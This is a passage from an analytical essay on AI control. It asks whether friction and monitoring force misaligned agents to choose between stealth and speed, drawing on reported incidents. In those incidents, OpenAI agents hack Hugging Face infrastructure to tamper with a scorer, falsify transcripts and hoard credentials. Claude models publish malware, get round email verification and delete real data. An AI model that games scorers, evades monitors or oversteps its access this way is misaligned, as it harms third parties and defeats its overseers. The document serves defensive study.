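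The last alert came 68 days after the first message. The agents were extremely conspicuous, but acting fast had few consequences for them, because nobody who saw the early signs both understood them and had the authority to stop the tests. OpenAI has since told its staff to pause the activity behind the most severe alerts unless they can confirm within 30 minutes that the alert is a false alarm.

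Hugging Face and OpenAI linked the intrusion to the agents by comparing records. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July, and the next day OpenAI, as a customer, asked whether the attack had affected its data. On 20 July, OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files. Hugging Face had already replaced two of them while responding to the attack, and its investigation had found an OpenAI server name and the same outside account that the agents had used for storage. Once the two companies compared these details, they established the link within a day. This is the pooled monitoring discussed earlier, although here it started only after the break-in was over.

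#### Motive

*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) summarises an inquiry by METR and Redwood Research into the agents' written reasoning. The agents' most common reason for joining the attack was to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked, so that they could trick or tamper with it. OpenAI found that 93% of the tasks the agents discussed on the message board came from a set of 198 that none of its models had ever solved. The effort was pointless because the scorer didn't make the check that the agents were trying to defeat.

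Some agents drifted away from wanting only a score. According to OpenAI, they stopped reasoning about their own tasks and began to collect access, credentials and information that might be useful to the group. This is the closest the incident came to instrumental convergence. It suggests that a score-seeker can begin to behave like an agent with a broader interest in resources, at least while it is part of a group that shares them.

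#### Concealment

The agents put a lot of work into disguising their cheating. They tried to edit their own transcripts but failed to change the originals. They did find a way to make a transcript show a different command from the one they had run, and at least 96 transcripts, more than 7% of those examined, contain such false entries. All the false entries the investigators saw were small tests that a reader would easily notice.

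The agents were trying to fool the scorer, and only rarely seemed to want to deceive people. That is reassuring about their motives, but an agent that can falsify a transcript for a scorer may also be able to falsify one for an auditor. The inquiry covered little outside 7 to 13 July, so it doesn't rule out more serious concealment before or after.

A Hugging Face employee told Fortune (2026) that the agent had been somewhat cautious, mapping out what it could do without trying to break things. Agents on the message board also waited when another agent asked for time to prepare its next step. The agents could restrain themselves, but they seem to have done so to coordinate their work rather than to avoid detection. They crashed the service they depended on, which a group trying to stay under a monitor's threshold would be unlikely to do.

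#### Copies that disagreed, and access that accumulated

In this incident, copies of a model didn't all act on the same goals, although the discussion of splitting assumed that they would probably share them. Some agents read the message board, recognised an attack on real infrastructure and left. Others took destructive steps to stop the transfer of private data. Another agent had doubts about running code on Hugging Face's systems, but went ahead after a second agent set a six-minute deadline and told it to proceed. An agent that divides its work among many copies therefore runs some risk that one will refuse or even sabotage the operation, though most hesitant copies may give in when another copy presses them.

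Access also outlasted the agents that had gained it. OpenAI cleared the first message board in early July, but the main model had trained while that board existed, and its agents soon built another. On 19 July, agents running a different model found material that earlier agents had left in a shared store and used it to regain administrator access to an internal service. None needed to plan months ahead. Each was hurrying to finish its own task, but together they accumulated access over ten weeks. Defenders who look only for a patient agent would miss this kind of slow acquisition.

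OpenAI reported that by 23 July it had shut down all work involving the family of models at fault. It then discovered one more version and shut that down on 29 July. It may have missed this version at first because it had little traffic. The shutdowns fit METR's conclusion that agents could not keep a large deployment running against a determined effort to stop it, although these agents were pursuing scores and apparently weren't trying to survive.

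### Anthropic's four incidents

Anthropic's four incidents were smaller. They involved seven runs, and in each run one copy of Claude worked alone for 10 to 34 hours. The task was always to break into a fictional target and retrieve hidden information. Claude was told in the prompts that it had no internet access, but a setup mistake had left the connection open.

In one run, Claude Mythos 5 came up against ordinary account checks on the real internet. It was trying to publish a malicious package on PyPI, the public registry for Python software, and needed an email address to open an account. The email services it tried required a phone number, and a phone number cost money. It tried several ways of getting money, including cryptocurrency and payment credentials, but all of them failed. It eventually opened the PyPI account using an address from a free email service that PyPI accepted.

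The run lasted 1,881 actions. Mythos 5 decided within the first 70 to upload the package but didn't publish it until around action 1,400, so trying to get an account and publish took up about 70% of the run. PyPI's automatic security systems removed the package after about an hour, by which time 15 systems had installed it.

The checks greatly delayed the model but neither stopped it nor made it more discreet. It tried one email service after another until it found one that required less verification. It had no money, and even a small balance might have got it through much sooner, because getting past a text-message check costs little. Each service saw only its own failed sign-ups, but anyone comparing them across services could have noticed the attempts.

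When Anthropic later replayed part of the run and asked the model why it was continuing, the model said it would stop if it met identity verification that looked genuine. A real check may therefore help show a confused model that it has left the test. But Anthropic found the model's answers to such questions inconsistent, and nobody knows whether it would have stopped.

The other incidents show that conspicuous behaviour can go unnoticed. Anthropic reports that an internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets before it broke into one company's application. Claude Opus 4.7 downloaded user data in bulk from a company that it recognised as real, and deleted records there. Anthropic found both cases on 24 July, only a day after it began the search of its records described earlier, and no alarm led it to either one.

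Anthropic found no coordination between agents, no goals beyond the assigned task, and no concealment, though one of its experiments slightly complicates the last finding. Mythos 5 acknowledged possible real-world harm in 27% of its answers when told that the operators would not read them, compared with 13% otherwise. Anthropic considers the effect modest, and the experiment measured what the model said when questioned, not what it did during the run. Anthropic has agreed to give METR wide access for an independent investigation.

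### How people found out

In the statistical model discussed earlier, a monitor notices an agent because the agent takes too much too quickly. Few of the known cases were discovered that way.

| What revealed the activity | Case | Would going slower have hidden it? |
|---|---|---|
| Firewall alerts about mining traffic | ROME | Probably not |
| Crash of a shared service | OpenAI's agents, 4 July | Yes |
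| Alert about unusual use of credentials | OpenAI's agents, 19 July | Perhaps |
| Automatic removal of a malicious package | Claude Mythos 5 | Probably not |
| Someone who recognised malicious code | AISI's test | Probably not |
| Search of old transcripts | Anthropic's four incidents | No, if the records survive |

The crash was the only case in which the volume of activity clearly exposed the agent. In most of the others, the type of action did. Breaking into a server or publishing malware looks suspicious even when an agent does it slowly. Renting a server or using some extra GPU-hours is ordinary behaviour, so the rate matters much more. The incidents so far include almost no ordinary behaviour of this kind, so they hardly test the premise that an agent is easier to detect when it acquires resources faster.

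### Cases that nobody would know about

The known cases are also a biased sample. Suppose defenders eventually discover 90% of fast acquisitions but only 10% of slow ones. If agents attempted both equally often, nine out of ten known cases would be fast. Even finding no slow cases would be weak evidence that none had occurred. If there had been ten, defenders would have a 35% chance of missing them all, and that chance would fall below 5% only if there had been about 30.

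Recent attempts are also less likely to have been discovered. If an agent began a two-year plan in January 2026 and ran a 3% risk of discovery each month, it would have a 72% chance of still being undiscovered that December, with more than a year of the plan left.

Some cases are missing because companies have not disclosed them. Moody (2026), in *AI Agents Are Not Going "Rogue"*, describes OpenAI agents that took over an old German-language wiki and used it as another message board. They opened an account with almost the same name as one of the wiki's administrators. The public learned of this in September 2026, and OpenAI had apparently known for many months. Even an independent review can't fully make up for such nondisclosure, since METR let companies leave its exercise without public notice.

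There are still reasons to doubt that many large, slow thefts have gone unnoticed. METR judged early 2026 models to be poor at stealth, and the models depended on written reasoning that their developers could read. Any hidden cases from that period are therefore more likely to be small. These reasons will weaken as models improve, and they apply mainly to agents that run on their developers' own systems.

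Anthropic searched its transcripts more widely and found nothing else as serious as the four incidents. This is better evidence than a lack of alarms, because a search of old records can also find misbehaviour that set off no alarm. But Anthropic closely examined only the transcripts with signs of internet access. An agent could have padded its requests for computing power, or run extra work on its own company's GPUs, without leaving such signs.

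## Is forcing the choice the main value of friction?

Friction can help defenders without forcing an agent to choose between stealth and speed. It can stop a weak agent outright, use up an agent's money, give defenders more time, deter an attempt, or leave records that show who was responsible. Which of these matters most depends on how capable the agent is and on whether anyone is watching.

### What a higher account price changes

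Suppose an agent has $1,000 to spend on accounts, and the price of an account rises from $0.10 to $100. It can now buy 10 accounts instead of 10,000. As in the earlier examples, it can hide 100 GPU-hours a day in each account. The table shows the most it can take in one day without standing out.

| Monitoring | Accounts at $0.10 | Accounts at $100 | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Whatever the provider can supply | Whatever the provider can supply | None |
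| Each account separately | 1,000,000 GPU-hours | 1,000 GPU-hours | 1,000-fold |
| The agent's accounts together | 10,000 GPU-hours | 316 GPU-hours | About 32-fold |

Forcing the choice takes both friction and monitoring. Without monitoring, a higher price for accounts hardly matters, because the agent can take everything through one account. If accounts are cheap and the provider checks each one separately, the agent can spread its acquisitions across many accounts and be both fast and hidden.

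A cap on each account works even without monitoring. If an account can use only 10 GPU-hours a day, the price rise cuts what the agent gets each day from 100,000 GPU-hours to 100. But the agent is then slow because it can't afford more accounts, and it has no reason to hide.

Pooling the records partly replaces friction. At the old price of $0.10 per account, pooling achieves what checking accounts separately would achieve only if accounts cost $10. Once accounts cost $100, pooling removes only about two thirds of what is left.

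That comparison assumes a fixed budget. If the agent has a fixed target instead, the price rise and pooling reinforce each other. To hide 10,000 GPU-hours a day under separate checking, it needs 100 accounts, so the price rise adds about $10,000 to its costs. Under pooling it needs 10,000 accounts, and the price rise adds about $1 million.

Real price differences are much smaller than 1,000-fold. The University of Cambridge's *Price of a bot army revealed across hundreds of online platforms* attributes the high prices of fake accounts in Japan and Australia to the cost of SIM cards and to photo ID rules. The average price of a fake account was $0.08 in Russia and about 60 times that in Japan. A 60-fold price rise would cut the amount the agent could take while hidden by a factor of about 60 under separate checking and about 8 under pooling.

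Cheap verifications also fail more often. When the researchers tried to verify fake US Facebook accounts, 21% of attempts worked with one large supplier and over 90% with another. Much of the difference came from virtual phone numbers, which many platforms have learned to block. At a 21% success rate, a working account costs nearly five times the listed price, so platforms can raise the real price by blocking these numbers, without any change in the law.

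### What friction does without forcing a choice

Stopping an agent is the best outcome, but it requires that the agent fail and that someone remember the failure. An agent with a 10% chance of passing each of three checks gets through all three only 0.1% of the time. If it can try each check ten times, its chance of getting through rises to 28%. An agent with a 95% chance at each check gets through all three on the first attempt 86% of the time, so friction rarely stops it.

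Using up an agent's money also works best against weak agents. An agent that spends its last $1,000 on accounts can't buy 500 GPU-hours at $2 each, but an agent with $1 million would barely notice the same expense.

Sandia National Laboratories' *Basics of Physical Protection Systems* (2010), a set of training slides on guarding nuclear sites, treats delay as effective only after detection. The IAEA gives the same advice, because guards can't respond to an intruder they don't know about. Suppose a theft takes 60 minutes and guards need 30 to arrive. They will arrive in time if an alarm sounds in minute 10, but not if it sounds in minute 40. Thicker walls outside the first sensor wouldn't change either result, because they would delay the thief only before the alarm.

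This view is too strict for AI agents. An unwatched fence only delays a burglar, but delay can stop a misaligned agent, because its developer may replace it before it has gathered the resources it needs. In the earlier two-year plan, a 7% monthly risk of replacement would by itself leave the agent an 18% chance of finishing. Friction that stretched the plan to three years would cut that chance to 7%, even if nobody was watching.

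Deterrence is harder to credit to friction because it leaves little evidence. Sandia says in its slides that deterrence is impossible to measure, and the IAEA warns that the absence of attacks on a site doesn't prove that its defences deter them. AI developers can get better evidence by running the same model thousands of times with and without a particular check. But a model may behave differently outside the test if it detects that it is being tested.

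Deterrence overlaps with the forced choice. An agent that avoids taking resources quickly for fear of detection, but still takes them slowly, has only changed its method. Friction deters the agent from taking resources at all only if the expected penalty exceeds the gain on both the fast and the slow route.

Records are still somewhat useful however fast the agent goes. In *Here's How Real Security Systems Should Be Designed*, Purvis (2013) interviewed Mary Lynn Garcia, who wrote a textbook on physical protection. Garcia thinks cameras contribute little during a break-in and are mainly useful afterwards, when footage can show who did it and how. RAND's *Infinite Potential* describes an exercise in which participants advised a US president on a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents. Attribution emerged as a key need because other countries' responses would depend on it. Account records could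 help show which model was responsible and who, if anyone, had helped it.

### Weak, middling and very capable agents

The largest value of friction changes as agents improve.

| Agent | Largest value of friction | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Weak: often fails the checks | Stopping it | An agent that can't open an account has no choice to make |
| Middling: passes the checks but can't reliably fool monitors | Forcing the choice | It can get resources, but taking them faster exposes it |
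| Very capable: passes the checks and can fool monitors or survive discovery | Buying time | It may not have to choose, but some steps still take time |

An agent can be much worse at one chokepoint than at another. The models in AISI's 2025 tests, for example, failed the identity check but handled cryptocurrency well. A defender who wants to stop agents should put the hardest check at the chokepoint where they perform worst.

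The middling category may be wide at present. METR judged that early 2026 agents were much weaker at stealth than at engineering, which suggests that agents will learn to get resources some time before they learn to hide it well. Defenders can prolong that period with better monitoring, because agents then need more skill to hide what they are doing.

A very capable agent could take a lot of resources quickly and falsify the records, or keep operating after discovery on servers its developer can't reach. Deception is less useful against physical limits. A cap of a few kilobits per second on outgoing data would still make copying a large model take years, if the cap holds. Records kept by outside companies may also survive, but they help only if people can still act on them. The delay that friction causes is probably worth more, though it too helps only if defenders use it.

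Forcing the choice is therefore the main value of friction for middling agents, if somebody is monitoring them. For agents in the other two categories, friction has a different main value.

### Adding layers against an agent that must hide

MIRI gives a reason to expect friction and monitoring to work well against middling agents. In ordinary cybersecurity, a defender who makes one mistake may lose the secret, but an adversary that has to stay hidden loses if anyone catches it once. The defender can therefore keep adding layers of detection until cheating is no longer worth the risk. If each layer has a 20% chance of detecting the agent, independently of the others, five layers catch it 67% of the time and ten catch it 89% of the time.

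Cankaya's *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* applies the argument to an agreement between rival governments that each want to check how the other uses its AI chips. An open attacker can try as often as it likes, but one that wants to stay hidden has to succeed every time, so inspectors checking a random sample need to catch only one violation. If each violation has a 1% chance of being discovered, a cheater that commits 200 has an 87% chance of being caught at least once.

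These figures hold only if the layers are independent. Ten monitors that all read the same log fail together if an agent can edit the log. Cankaya also notes that attackers can rehearse in secret on a copy of the system and use only methods that worked there, but argues that they must still get through every layer at once, on every attempt.

Each layer also adds false alarms. If ten layers each wrongly flag 1% of honest accounts, nearly 10% of honest accounts end up with at least one flag. Cankaya points out that a failed check doesn't show whether cheating, a hardware fault or a software error caused it. Cheaters have less to fear if they can blame malfunctions, but treating every fault as cheating will wreck the agreement. Cankaya wants both sides to agree in advance on a series of increasingly detailed disclosures to establish the cause. A cloud provider could similarly ask a flagged customer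 for more evidence in stages before closing the account.

The more basic weakness is that the argument fails once the agent no longer needs to hide. Sandia tells designers to assume that an intruder will use covert tactics until detected and overt tactics afterwards. Nine more alarms after the first would make almost no difference to an agent that expects to be shut down tomorrow or already has copies out of reach.

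Once the agent stops hiding, the remaining barriers need to hold for longer than defenders take to respond. The National Nuclear Security Administration's *PPS Design* (2025), which covers barriers at research reactors, lists forcing an adversary onto predictable routes as one of their goals, but also places delay after detection. A defender who has spent the whole budget on detecting a hidden agent has nothing left to slow it down when it acts openly.

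### Whether the agent just goes elsewhere

Friction at one provider may send an agent to another that nobody watches. Criminologists call this displacement. Guerette and Bowers (2009), in *Assessing the Extent of Crime Displacement and Diffusion of Benefits*, reviewed 102 evaluations of measures that make crime harder or riskier in a particular setting. These evaluations contained about 570 checks for displacement to other places, times, targets, methods or offences.

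The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing's *The Evidence on Displacement* reports that displacement appeared in 26% of the checks. In 27%, the opposite happened, with benefits spreading beyond what the measure covered. In 13 studies that allowed a comparison, displacement to other places was on average smaller than the reduction in crime. One of the Center's examples is close to an identity check at a bank. New identification procedures greatly reduced cheque fraud in Sweden, with no evidence that offenders turned to other crimes.

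The 26% is the share of checks that found signs of displacement, not the share of crime that moved. The reviewers counted any result "consistent with" displacement, and the Center for Problem-Oriented Policing recommends treating the figures as only a general guide. The figures may be too low, because researchers can miss offenders who move to another jurisdiction or switch to internet fraud.

There are stronger reasons to expect more displacement among AI agents. Human offenders often don't move elsewhere because they know only certain places and methods, have little time, or acted only because the opportunity was easy. Career criminals and people who want money are more likely to move. A misaligned agent that wants resources has a similar motive and fewer limits, since it can read a new provider's instructions in seconds and its copies can try many providers at once. When Claude Mythos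 5 couldn't open an email account with one service, it tried others until one accepted it.

Friction can stop some agents and still leave defenders worse off if it pushes the rest to a provider that catches fewer of them. Suppose 100 agents use a provider that catches 40 of them, so 60 escape. New checks make 30 agents give up and send the other 70 to a provider that catches only 5%. About 67 now escape. In this example, the checks help only if at most 63 agents move.

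The provider that introduced the checks would see all its misaligned customers disappear and might call the policy a success. Garcia makes the same point about theft. If a thief goes down the street to rob somebody else, the first site is safe but society has gained nothing.

Moving may still put the agent at a disadvantage. If the unwatched provider has only 50 chips to rent, an agent that wanted 5,000 has to settle for far fewer or approach several providers. Checks at the largest providers therefore help more when the alternatives are small. Defenders also need to compare total losses across providers, because no single provider can measure displacement.

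### Whether closing the slow path provokes an open attempt

If defenders get good at detecting slow resource acquisition, an agent may act openly instead. *Can the AI afford to wait?* argues that an AI that considers waiting risky may try to seize power sooner, so attempts would come from earlier and less capable systems than people expect.

The earlier two-year plan shows why the agent's strength matters. Suppose a fast grab would work 20% of the time, and better monitoring raises the monthly risk of discovery from 3% to 10%, which leads the agent to grab at once. Its chance of success falls from 48% to 20%, and defenders can learn from the 80% of attempts that fail.

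An agent whose fast grab would work 45% of the time makes the same switch, but its chance of success falls only from 48% to 45%. If a successful fast grab does twice as much harm as successful slow taking, the expected harm from this agent nearly doubles, from 0.48 to 0.90 times the harm of successful slow taking. For the weaker agent, expected harm still falls slightly, from 0.48 to 0.40.

A failed attempt is useful only if people respond to it. *Warning Shots for AI Existential Risk* argues that a warning has to come early enough for people to react, and says it is quite plausible that no warning will produce an adequate response. *Will there be warning shots?*, on the website If Anyone Builds It, argues that the world isn't prepared to make full use of such warnings. In 2026, OpenAI tightened its rules on alerts after the Hugging Face intrusion, but only after missing several earlier signs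 that should have led it to do so.

If a strong agent openly tried to acquire resources, defenders would have much worse options. *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025) examines three responses to a rogue AI that has already spread around the world: a high-altitude electromagnetic pulse, a global internet shutdown, and specialised AI tools to fight it. The first two would greatly harm the people they were meant to protect.

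Defenders should therefore block slow, stealthy resource acquisition while agents that act openly are still likely to fail. Before they do, they should have a working response to fast attempts. Allowing slow acquisition to avoid provoking an agent is a poor alternative, because an agent that gathers resources quietly may become strong enough to succeed when it acts openly.

### What honest users pay

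Misaligned agents are presumably a tiny share of customers, so honest people bear most of the burden of friction. If a provider charged each of its million honest customers $100 to open an account, they would pay $100 million in total to make one agent's accounts expensive.

Opening a fake account can take far more time, effort or money than opening an honest one. An identity check takes an honest customer a few minutes, while an agent has to forge a document or pay someone to lend an identity. The best friction makes this gap large, whereas a flat fee adds the same amount to both.

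A refundable deposit also burdens a misaligned agent more than an honest customer, if someone is monitoring. At 5% interest, a $100 deposit costs an honest customer $5 a year. An agent with $1,000 can hold only 10 accounts at a time, and it loses the deposit on any account that the provider catches. Clifford Chance's *Roundtable on Agentic Payments and the Emerging Regulatory Landscape* (2026) records a similar suggestion, made at a June meeting on payments by AI agents, that higher-value transactions should require insurance or a stake.

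Some friction would make honest uses of agents impossible. Jin, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Web4 Agent Economy*, note that a standard US online card payment costs the seller 2.9% plus $0.30 and commonly takes one to three business days to settle. They counted 11.64 million payments over 30 days in a payment system built for software, worth $639,049 in total, or about 5 cents each on average. Card fees on those payments would have been about $3.5 million, more than five times what the buyers spent. The buyers could have combined small purchases into one payment, but an agent that buys from a different seller each time can't easily do that.

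Cankaya expects governments and companies to accept a system for checking AI hardware only if it costs less than 10% as much as the hardware it monitors, and ideally less than 1%. Friction that honest users won't tolerate may be removed before it affects a patient agent.

### Payment systems built for AI agents

Companies are already removing some of this friction. The system that Jin and colleagues measured uses x402, a protocol that lets software pay for something on the web as part of requesting it. The seller's server replies to the request with a price, and the agent signs a payment, usually in a cryptocurrency pegged to the dollar. A company acting as a facilitator then submits the payment to a blockchain and covers the transaction fee.

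KPMG's *The next era of payments* lists the steps that disappear: setting up an account with each supplier, waiting for identity checks, and getting manual approval. *Hardening x402* (2026) describes x402 as the first payment method that agents can use natively, "without human approval, at machine speed". In July 2026, the Linux Foundation (2026) took over the protocol from the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase and launched a body to run it. The body's 40 members include Visa, Mastercard, Google, Amazon Web Services and Stripe.

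In the account-price example, this is like cutting the price to almost nothing, because anyone can create a new wallet for free. Pooling alone then sets no firm limit on how much the agent can hide, because it can always add accounts. Sellers of large amounts of computing power can still ask who the buyer is, but an agent that buys model access query by query may never deal with one.

Splitting payments is nearly free as well. In *How Agentic Is Agentic Commerce?*, Ling, Zhou and colleagues (2026) examined 136.7 million x402 payments made over 280 days to June 2026 on Base, the blockchain that Jin and colleagues also studied. The payments were worth $44.1 million. About 21% were fictitious, meaning the money went back to the same wallet or round a closed loop, and another 64% stayed within groups of linked wallets. Facilitators paid the transaction fees, which came to about $356,000, or a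 quarter of a cent per payment.

The same study shows that x402 makes pooled monitoring easier. Every payment is on a public ledger, so Ling and colleagues could link wallets across the whole system, mostly by finding a shared source of funds. But they couldn't classify the remaining 15% of payments, which may come from independent buyers or groups they failed to link. Shared funding also doesn't prove shared control, since an honest company may fund wallets for thousands of customers. An agent trying to hide would presumably fund its wallets separately.

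Facilitators could serve as chokepoints, since Ling and colleagues identified only 30 on Base, one of them dominant. *Hardening x402* reports that each payment request includes a web address, a description and a reason, which the facilitator receives as plain text. It treats this as a privacy risk and proposes filtering out personal data before the payment goes through. Filtering would protect honest users, but a filter that removed too much would also leave investigators with less information. Even without filtering, an agent could give a false reason.

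Registering agents doesn't by itself solve the problem that new identities are easy to create. Jin and colleagues counted 386,665 agent identities in a public registry that can also store feedback on each agent's conduct. About 62% of them were on a single blockchain, which had only one feedback record for every 20 identities, so most identities there had no recorded history to help a seller judge them.

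So far, the market is too small to support many agents. Ling and colleagues could trace only $187,861 in payments to services they could name, or about $20,000 a month. That is roughly a fifth of the earlier estimate of the cost of running one copy of a large model. If all the payments they couldn't show to be fictitious were genuine, the total would be about $2.2 million a month, enough for 23 copies. Clifford Chance reports that x402 volumes have fallen substantially and that OpenAI has withdrawn a pilot of instant purchases.

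Companies are nevertheless building these systems largely outside existing payment regulation, according to the same roundtable notes. Participants proposed registries of verified agents and expected merchants to decide which agents to accept. They also thought developers should build in safeguards from the start because the technology is moving quickly. Safeguards will be easier to introduce while the sums are small and few honest businesses depend on paying without an identity check.
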